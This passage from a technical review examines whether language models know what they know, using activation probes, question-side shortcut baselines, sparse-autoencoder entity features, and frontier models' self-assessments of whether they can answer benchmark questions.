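The probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built, as described earlier, uses the difference between two averages as a direction. The model answers thousands of questions, always taking its likeliest next token. If μ₊ is the average of its activations for the questions it got right and μ₋ the average for those it got wrong, the direction is w = μ₊ − μ₋. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each of these is a list of 4,096 numbers. A new question with activations h then gets this score:

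score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score means that the question lies on the "right" side.

The researchers set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose which layer to probe. Early layers did poorly, and scores leveled off about halfway through the model. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Training on 160 graded questions was enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540.

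The researchers deliberately used a simple linear probe, because a more flexible classifier might score higher by computing something from the activations that the model itself never computes. If a linear boundary in the activations separates right answers from wrong ones, the model's later layers could easily use the same information.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about whether an answer is right. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, that the information concerns this model rather than the question, or that the scores mean the same thing on other kinds of questions. For Ministral 8B, the direction learned from trivia ranked questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.84, but all the scores had shifted. The cutoff between "right" and "wrong" that worked on trivia therefore gave an accuracy of only 50% on cities, while a probe trained on the city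 questions reached 77%.

### From trivia to other subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained each direction only on trivia questions and tested it on five other question sets. The table gives the range of AUROC across their six models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. The assessor, their predictor outside the model, is a logistic regression on an OpenAI embedding of each question.

| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
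|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible assessor built from decision trees beat the probe for all six, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.90. So a probe's AUROC of 0.8 on the kind of questions it was trained on is very little evidence of self-knowledge, because a predictor without access to the model can do better.

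On new factual subjects and simple arithmetic, the probe usually beat the text-based assessors, often by a wide margin. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence of a signal about the model's own competence that the question's text doesn't contain. The arithmetic results suggest instead that what the assessors learned from trivia didn't carry over to arithmetic. They scored around or below chance, even though the text of a question like "What is 5 plus 2?" shows that it is easy. A fairer comparison is with a probe on another question-answering model, as in the tests by Ashuach and colleagues.

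The most extreme scores also suggest that much of what the probe detects is how famous a person is. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith had the lowest. Someone without access to the model could have ranked them in much the same order.

The trivia direction failed on GSM8K in every model, and more training data didn't help. Directions trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, so the activations do hold relevant information, but along a different direction. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which is hard to reconcile with a single internal signal that the model will answer correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues accept that some of these directions capture cues specific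 to one dataset.

The probe beat stated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons, partly because small models of the time stated their confidence poorly. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence scored within 0.002 of chance on four of the six sets, as it would if the model wrote nearly the same number every time. The stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, beat its probe on simple arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835) and on GSM8K (0.598 against 0.499).

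Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt called for an answer in a fixed format. The activations for those questions lay at the far negative end of the direction, beyond those for questions the models answered incorrectly. The researchers conclude that the direction also captures confidence. That seems plausible, though "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer in training, so the averages already leaned toward such cases. The evidence is also only correlational, because the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the model would abstain more or less often.

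### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

If a probe mostly detects difficulty, it matters whether that is difficulty for humans or for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tested this on about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Human difficulty comes from the results of large numbers of students, analyzed with item response theory, a statistical method that puts the difficulty of questions on a common scale. The model's difficulty is measured by the share of its attempts that succeed. The researchers trained a separate probe for each measure, along with predictors based only on which words a problem contained. The table gives the rank correlations between the predictions and the true values.

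| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words only | Own success: probe | Own success: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

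The probes recover how hard a question is for humans more accurately than how hard it is for the model. Where the two overlap, a probe trained on the model's results can do well by using human difficulty as a proxy for the model's.

Part of the gap comes from the measurements. Human ratings pool many students, while the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B come from five attempts per problem, so they can take only six values. Even a perfect predictor of the true rate would not reach a correlation of 1 with such noisy labels. The model also succeeded more often at higher effort, which leaves fewer failures to rank. But noise cannot explain the whole gap, because it is still more than 0.2 for the two Qwen models, which made 50 attempts per problem.

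The activations predict the model's own success less well than they predict human difficulty, but their gain over the words alone is larger for the model's success. Compared with the word-only columns, they add between 0.15 and 0.19 for the model's success and between 0.09 and 0.15 for human difficulty.

The probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did, but this doesn't show that the extra part is specific to that model. Human difficulty is a poor stand-in for what language models in general find hard. For example, a problem with a lot of routine algebra may stop most students but almost no models. The result therefore distinguishes what is hard for models from what is hard for people, but distinguishing one model from another would require probes on other models.

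In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four open reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, all to predict how long one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, would reason about an olympiad problem. The readings from any two models had a rank correlation of at least 0.926, although each correlated only 0.77 to 0.79 with the actual lengths. Some agreement was expected because the probes had the same target, but they agreed more with one another than with that target, which suggests that they picked up the same features of the problems and made the same mistakes. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations along the probe's direction at one layer, the probe's later readings changed but the length of the reasoning did not.

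A probe can be useful even if we don't know whether it detects something about the model or only about the question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a system that used probes to choose a model for each problem matched the best single model on the MATH benchmark at about 70% lower cost.

### How much of the score comes from the question?

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much hallucination prediction relies on the question. They worked with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and began by looking for shortcuts in popular datasets.

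The most obvious cue a probe can use is the question's topic. If a model gets most science questions right and most history questions wrong, a probe can score well by recognizing the topic. Question type works the same way. On Mintaka, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B was right on 73% of yes-or-no questions and 40% of those with a numerical answer. Faulty labels are a less obvious cue. The dataset ParaRel asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A probe can then score well by learning that answers to questions about people's fields tend to be marked wrong, a pattern that comes from how the dataset was labeled.

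Removing every shortcut by hand is hopeless, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect. They take sBERT, an embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a predictor on its encoding of each question to forecast whether Llama will be right. They assume that sBERT captures the topic and format of a question about as well as Llama does but has almost no knowledge of its own. The score of this predictor is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), and subtraction gives the rest:

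model-side contribution ≈ score of the probe on Llama − AQE

On six datasets, the AQE for the 8-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 AUROC. Earlier studies had interpreted scores above 0.80 on some of these datasets as signs of self-awareness, but a tiny model without access to Llama's activations scored nearly as high.

The researchers then made harder versions of the datasets. In some they removed question types that are easy to guess, and in others they tested the probe only on topics it wasn't trained on. The table shows three datasets, and the remainder column is calculated from the two columns before it.

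| Dataset and version | Probe on Llama 3 8B | AQE | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new topics | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain, original | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

Explain is the researchers' own set of requests for a longer description of a person, place or work. For the original Mintaka, they report a remainder of 0.085 because they subtracted a number other than the AQE they list.

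The probes' scores fall in every harder version, so a good part of the original performance did depend on shortcuts. The remainder is harder to interpret. The sBERT predictor learned from Llama's track record that Llama is better at science than at history, so the AQE includes whatever model-side information an outsider can learn from past results. The remainder probably also includes some question-side information, because a tiny embedding model will miss things that any capable reader would notice, such as how obscure a novel is. In the trivia test by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, where the outside predictors had a richer embedding, the same subtraction would give a negative remainder for most of the models.

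Seo and colleagues tested a much cruder signal. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This signal did worse than the probe on the original datasets but better on the harder versions of ParaRel (0.731 to 0.703) and Mintaka (0.755 to 0.728). A few output probabilities carry little information about a question's topic, so the signal's performance suffers less when the topics change. The probe still did better on Explain, where one word is a poor summary of the answer.

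Seo and colleagues apply the same distinction to SelfAware, a 2023 dataset intended to test whether models know what they don't know. It mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", and a model scores well by telling them apart. But the label for the mountain question stays "unanswerable" for a model with 1 billion parameters, one with 70 billion and a human, however much any of them knows about mountains. Getting it right depends on reading the question carefully. Even if a model also needs to know that it has no holidays to remember, whereas a person could simply answer, that is knowledge about language models as a class and doesn't help to show what a particular model has stored.

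### Do the two contributions add?

The subtraction assumes that the question's and the model's contributions are additive. If they were, removing question cues would lower the AQE and leave the remainder unchanged. But in the table the remainder doubles for ParaRel, falls by more than half for Explain and barely changes for Mintaka. Seo and colleagues read the increases as a sign that probes use model-side information more once the shortcuts are gone, but AUROC would produce such changes even if probes did not.

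An AUROC starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1, so the better a predictor already is, the less any new information can add. The effect is easy to calculate in a textbook case. Suppose that the question and the model each supply one signal, that the two are independent, and that each follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. Let z be the point on the standard bell curve below which a share equal to the AUROC lies. The best combination of the two signals then satisfies

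z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

A model-side signal with an AUROC of 0.70 by itself would add 0.03 to the AUROC of a question-side signal that scores 0.826, as in the original ParaRel. It would add 0.14 if the question-side signal scored only 0.576, as in the harder version. The gain would be more than four times as large even though the model had not changed.

Running the formula backward gives the strength the model-side signal would need to produce the scores in the table. Between the original version and the one with new topics, this falls from 0.78 to 0.69 for ParaRel, from 0.81 to 0.65 for Explain, and from 0.73 to 0.70 for Mintaka. By this calculation, the model-side signal shrinks in all three datasets, including the one where it doubles when calculated by subtraction.

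These figures depend on their assumptions, and the assumption that the two signals are independent is doubtful. An obscure name makes a question look hard and also makes recall fail, so the signals surely overlap. The harder versions also use different test questions, and the probe may have learned things that don't transfer. But if two reasonable ways of combining the same scores disagree even on whether the model's share went up or down, the AQE cannot measure that share. It is still a useful warning of how well a predictor without access to the model can do.

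### Features that respond to unfamiliar names

Another approach is to find the parts of the network that react to missing knowledge and then change them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

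A few features in the middle layers responded almost only to one group or the other. One was active on "12 Angry Men" and "LeBron James", and another on the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented player Wilson Brown. The same features showed this pattern for all four kinds of entity, and the researchers found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B by adding the "unknown" feature's direction to its activations. The model declined to answer almost every question and even refused to discuss a famous player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals dropped sharply. Steering toward "unknown" also weakened the attention from later parts of the network to the name,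 which they normally use to retrieve facts about it. Because the features came from the base model, the researchers suggested that later training had repurposed an existing mechanism.

The push used in this steering was about twice the length of the whole activation vector, which weakens what looked like strong evidence that the model acts on a sense of what it knows. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering in Gemma 2 2B and then tested values that the feature takes in ordinary use. They copied its value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one. Abstention rose only a small fraction of the way to its level for unknown entities. A control test with a separate refusal direction did show clear effects at ordinary values, so the method can detect them.

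Che and Li also tested a direction made by subtracting average activations for known and unknown entities, which is a simple way to build a probe. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value produced much of the natural difference in abstention, but removing it eliminated little of that difference. In Gemma, removing it had the stronger effect. When removal has little effect, it may mean that other parts of the network carry the same information. Still, the two models differ enough that a direction that predicts abstention in both may have a different role in each.

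The "known" feature depends on what Gemma has stored, since a network can recognize LeBron James only if it learned about him. But models trained on similar text recognize mostly the same names, so an outsider can learn little more from the feature than from the name itself, even if the feature depends entirely on Gemma's memory. Ferrando and colleagues did not test names that Gemma knows and another model doesn't, which would show whether the feature gives information about Gemma that the name does not.

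### Errors that look like knowledge

Recognizing a name is also different from knowing the fact in question. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", and that association gives the right answer when a model is asked where he taught law, but the wrong one when it is asked where he was born. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's internal states differ between errors of this kind and correct recall.

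Researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning the model had drawn on something it had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

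The researchers then trained separate detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for Llama:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
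| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A probe can easily detect when Llama has little relevant information to draw on. The best probe is only moderately good at detecting when Llama confidently recalls something false, even after training on 1,000 examples of exactly that error. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only weakly whether what it recalls is true.

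This result follows partly from how the researchers sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated when it relied on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so the attention probe's failure is unsurprising. But they also disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token, which they had not used in the sorting, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

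Wikipedia page views are measured independently of Llama, but they come within 0.06 of the best probe's score on unassociated errors. So the errors that probes detect best can also be largely predicted without access to the model. On associated errors, page views are useless, but the last-token probe still scores 0.69. Some of that score may come from private information about the model's recall, but the probe also detects what the sentence asks for, and some kinds of fact lead to false associations more often than others.

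Associated errors are concentrated among well-known subjects. They make up about 1% of the errors for the least popular third of the scale and 29% for the most popular, so probes miss a larger share of errors about famous subjects. Training a model to refuse has the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that led it to make unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors and correct answers almost alike.

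Some signs of error appear only after the model starts writing its answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the internal signal of an answer's truth depends mostly on information from the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and more on the generated answer when it doesn't. A probe at the end of the question can't use information from the answer, because the model hasn't generated it yet.

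On reasoning problems, a model can also make mistakes after the question ends, while it works toward an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* therefore moved the probe to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the 2.6-billion-parameter model Ouro-RLTT had stated any answer. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same synthetic logic puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, so it was detecting more than the puzzle's difficulty. But a separate language model, fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well, so much of what the probe detected was also available in the text.

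## Do frontier models' self-assessments differ from one another?

Probes need a model's activations, which the companies behind the strongest proprietary models do not release. But anyone can ask these models whether they can answer a question and compare their replies. In 2026, Moran and Whiting of Pareto AI did this with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They used six benchmarks and usually withheld helpful information. SQuAD normally tests reading with questions about a Wikipedia passage, so without the passage it tests general knowledge. They removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The others were LegalBench (clauses in contracts), SciCode (scientific programming) and two sets of math problems, MATH and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Before attempting each question, the model gave a brief reason and a yes or no on whether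 it could answer without the missing information. The sampling temperature was zero, so each model gave its most likely reply.

Moran and Whiting looked for what they call individuated metacognition. A model has it if it can judge, question by question, what it in particular can do, without using the ability it is judging. This last condition matters a great deal in mathematics.

### One scale of difficulty

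Two models can rank questions identically by difficulty and still give different replies, because one has a lower threshold for answering yes. For example, model A might answer yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B to 30, all of which are among A's 80.

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 30 | 50 |
| A says no | 0 | 20 |

The ordinary correlation between the two sets of replies is only 0.33. Tetrachoric correlation allows for the difference in boldness. It assumes that each model has a hidden level of confidence, Z, which follows a bell curve across questions, and that the model says yes whenever Z is above its own threshold. The thresholds come from the models' yes-rates: 80% of a standard bell curve lies above −0.84 and 30% lies above 0.52. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between Z for A and Z for B that makes this equation true:

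P(Z_A > −0.84 and Z_B > 0.52) = share of questions to which both say yes

If the hidden levels were unrelated, both models would answer yes to 24 questions (80% of 30). In the table, they both answer yes to 30, the most their yes-rates allow, so the tetrachoric correlation is 1. Whenever they disagree, A answers yes and B answers no.

Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models, then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden scales that could explain all the correlations. If one scale is enough, the models in effect rank the questions in the same order from easiest to hardest, and each answers yes up to its own cutoff. The replies would then show where each model's cutoff is, but not which questions it can answer that the others can't.

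The table gives the share of the variance in confidence that the two largest factors account for. The researchers also ran a factor analysis on which questions the models got right. The last two columns give the correlation between questions' positions on the main confidence factor and their positions on the main performance factor. A question counts as contested if between 10% and 90% of the models said yes to it and between 10% and 90% got it right.

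| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD without passages | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |

SQuAD comes closest to a single shared scale, though its second factor is still large. Moran and Whiting attribute that factor to models that say yes to almost everything or almost nothing, because their correlations are hard to estimate. The models' weights on the first factor follow the curve this explanation predicts. But Moran and Whiting compared their factors with shuffled data, in which the models no longer agree on anything, and simulated data with exactly one shared scale and the same yes-rates would have been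 a better check. On LegalBench, the second factor is nearly as large as the first and also exceeds what shuffled data produce, so one scale doesn't seem to be enough.

Models that often answered yes on one benchmark tended to do so on the others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most confident.

The models' results on SQuAD also mostly follow one scale, with the first factor explaining 68% of the variance, so a shared sense of difficulty could predict success well. Its correlation with success is a fair 0.59 across all the SQuAD questions but only 0.23 on the contested ones. Some drop was inevitable, because removing the extremes lowers almost any correlation. The paper reports 1,015 contested questions but gives the test's size as 1,000, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, the correlation drops on contested questions in every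 benchmark that had one across all questions. The models' shared sense of difficulty mostly identifies the questions that nearly all of them can answer and those that almost none can. On LegalBench, the models also shared a sense of difficulty, but it had almost nothing to do with their results.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found a shared component without asking models for a yes or no. To calculate semantic entropy, one of the paper's measures, researchers sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Among open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, a model's semantic entropy on math problems had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with the share of other models that failed the problem. The correlation was still about 0.44 on problems the model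 got right. High semantic entropy is therefore partly a sign that a problem is hard for models in general, even when the model being measured can solve it.

### Is the more confident model the one that is right?

A shared scale doesn't explain all the variance, and the rest could be self-knowledge or noise. To find out which, Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs to see whether the one that said yes was more likely to be right than the one that said no. They call this pairwise calibration, but in this report's terms it measures discrimination.

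For each question, let c be 1 if a model says yes and 0 if it says no, and let p be 1 if it then answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Pairwise calibration is the rank correlation (Kendall's τ-b, which corrects for ties) between c_A − c_B and p_A − p_B across all questions. The logic is easiest to see with covariances, which can be split up:

cov(c_A − c_B, p_A − p_B) = [cov(c_A, p_A) − cov(c_A, p_B)] + [cov(c_B, p_B) − cov(c_B, p_A)]

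The first bracket measures how much better A's confidence tracks A's success than B's success, and the second makes the same comparison for B's confidence. The first bracket is zero if A's confidence reflects only general difficulty and the two models succeed equally often at each level of difficulty.

The average across all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH, and the values on the other three benchmarks were also small. The SQuAD and Omni-MATH averages were higher than chance would produce, but very low for a measure whose maximum is 1.

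But a low τ-b can be misleading. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, two models differ in confidence on 200 and in results on 200, with each model ahead on half of each group, and 40 questions are in both groups. If the more confident model is right on 24 of those 40, or 60%, it has a modest but real edge. Yet τ-b is only 0.038, about the same as on SQuAD, because the models rarely differ in both confidence and results on the same question.

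Such an edge could still come from general difficulty if one model is much better than the other. If B always replies no and always fails, its replies and results never vary, so every term that involves B is zero and only cov(c_A, p_A) is left. A rough estimate of which questions are hard is enough to make this term positive, even if A has no self-knowledge.

Moran and Whiting therefore compared pairs of models with similar accuracy. As they narrowed the permitted gap in accuracy, the average advantage fell toward zero on SQuAD, MMLU-Pro and every other benchmark except MATH. Narrowing the gap also leaves fewer pairs, so a small advantage could become hard to distinguish from noise.

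In another test, which keeps all the pairs, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model but kept every yes or no attached to its result. Shuffling doesn't change how well each model's confidence predicts its own success, but it removes the terms that link one model's confidence to the other's success. Except on MATH, pairwise calibration was much higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, so in the real data one model's yes or no predicts the other's success almost as well as its own.

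### What a yes or no leaves out

Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no replies because models from different companies use numerical scales differently. That is a sensible reason when comparing models, but the format also hides differences in degree of confidence, which might show some self-knowledge. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 55% sure will both answer yes. If the first is right and the second wrong, the difference in their confidence was informative, but the test does not record it.

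*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, spring 2026) tested 33 models on MMLU questions and asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC of that confidence ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty of these models had also taken a different test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer, and their performance on it did not predict their AUROC (rank correlation 0.00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.77. The two tests used different questions, so the form of the reply may not be the only cause. Even so, a model's poor result with yes-or-no replies is weak evidence about what it can express on a scale.

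Cacioli's results don't show that models know their own particular strengths either. The AUROC was stable when he split the questions into random halves, so some models do assess themselves better than others, but they may just be better at judging general difficulty. He also compared how informative each model's confidence was across six subject areas, but a model's profile on one half of the questions barely predicted its profile on the other half (a typical correlation of 0.16).

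In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate several aspects of their work after each task, and ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided self-reports and tested whether models can act on their confidence. He found increasingly strong evidence that frontier models released since early 2024 can do so, but the ability is limited and varies among models of similar capability. Both studies suggest that a single yes or no underestimates what models can tell about their chances of success, but neither shows how much of that is specific to each model.

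To address part of the problem, Moran and Whiting picked a typical model for each benchmark, asked it about every question 20 times at a higher temperature, and used the share of yes replies as a finer estimate. They compared this estimate with the average yes-or-no reply of all the models, and with a simple classifier based on countable features of the question and of the model's short explanation, such as its length and words like "maybe" or "wait". The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting the model's success.

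| Benchmark and model | Own estimate | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

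The classifier's wins suggest that a model's explanation can contain more information about how likely the model is to be correct than its yes-or-no answer does. But the classifier was trained on the model's graded answers, which the model itself never saw. On LegalBench it scored 0.66 from the question alone, so much of its success did not depend on the explanation.

The average of all the models' estimates matched or beat the model's own estimate in every row. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging would help even if each model had some. Suppose a model's success depends on general difficulty, with a variance of 1, and on something peculiar to the model, with a variance of 0.25. Suppose also that its own estimate is the sum of these two and noise with a variance of 1. The estimate then has a correlation of 0.75 with the model's underlying chance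 of success. Averaging the estimates of 20 such models removes nearly all the noise and nearly all the self-knowledge, and the correlation with any one model's chance of success rises to 0.88.

Asking the same model 20 times removes only the noise that changes from one reply to the next, not lasting quirks such as a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of long questions. A fairer test would check whether the model's own estimate improves a prediction that already uses the other models' average.

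Averaging doesn't always help. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026), models estimated quantities and gave a range for each. The correlation between the width of the range and the size of the error was 0.57 for GPT-5, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.47 for a mixed group.

The statistical model has problems mainly in mathematics and programming. On SciCode and Omni-MATH, the correlation matrices have clearly negative eigenvalues, which would imply factors with negative variance, an impossibility for real variables. The researchers take this as a sign that the hidden levels don't follow the bell curves that the method assumes, and they treat the factor results for all three reasoning benchmarks as exploratory. Pairwise calibration doesn't need that assumption, so it is the better evidence for those benchmarks.

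### Solving the problem to see whether one can

On MATH, pairwise calibration persisted when the models had similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting traced this to reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Median pairwise calibration was 0.129 when only one model in the pair was a reasoning model, and was not statistically significant when both models were of the same kind.

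The models' explanations showed why. When asked only whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first, then answered yes or no based on how the attempt went. To count such cases, the researchers wrote a detector that classed an explanation as an attempt if it had at least three of five features: phrases that announce a result, mathematical notation, words such as "substitute", numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. They checked a sample by hand but had no independent labels. They say the two kinds of model differed so much that the exact rule mattered little.

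In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. A reasoning model could solve the whole task in its hidden chain of thought before giving a number, so they set the reasoning budget to zero for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. All the models they tested overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would solve, except within the Claude family.

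Moran and Whiting regard the models' attempts at the problems as a confound. They add that if two reasoning models both compute the answer, there should be no signal between them, which is what they found. But this doesn't follow, because two students who try the same problem may well get different results, and each learns something about themselves from the attempt. If the models' attempts worked like this, the model whose attempt went well should have been right more often, and pairwise calibration should have been positive. The lack of signal suggests either that the models noticed the same difficulties and missed the same mistakes, or that two strong models differ on too few MATH problems for the test to detect anything.

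### Confidence after reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning versions of the same models. Each model worked on a question, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. The paper reports identical results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, so the 36 comparisons may not all be independent.

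More accurate answers don't explain the improvement. On a set of unambiguous factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time, compared with 64% for its non-reasoning counterpart, GLM-4. Yet GLM-Z1's stated confidence had a higher AUROC, at 0.72 compared with 0.64.

Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to find out which parts mattered. After each edit, the model had to give its answer and confidence on the basis of the text that was left. These are the results on trivia questions:

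| Reasoning left in place | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| All but the part about its confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| All but hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Only the steps that support the final answer | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the passage where the model assesses its own confidence has little effect on calibration error. The error rises most when the alternatives it considered and the points where it revised its reasoning are removed. The stated confidence therefore depends much more on reasoning about the question than on self-assessment. Non-reasoning models also improved when Yoon and colleagues gave them three examples of this style of reasoning. GLM-4's AUROC on trivia rose from 0.63 to 0.80.

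*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage on another task. Each model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states how likely the guess is to fall within a given number of years. The researchers took the true probabilities from US life tables. Five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. The probability that a man of 80 dies within ten years of a given age is a fact about men of 80, so a model can calculate it without any information about itself.

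Reasoning models do not always have this advantage. When Barkan and colleagues had models repeatedly predict their success during long software tasks, the reasoning models' predictions were no better than the others', and several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

### A second reader of the same reasoning

If the written reasoning contains the information behind a model's stated confidence, another model should be able to find it there. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used 270 questions to test this on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning produced by its R1 model. They controlled how long the model reasoned, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue when it would have stopped early.

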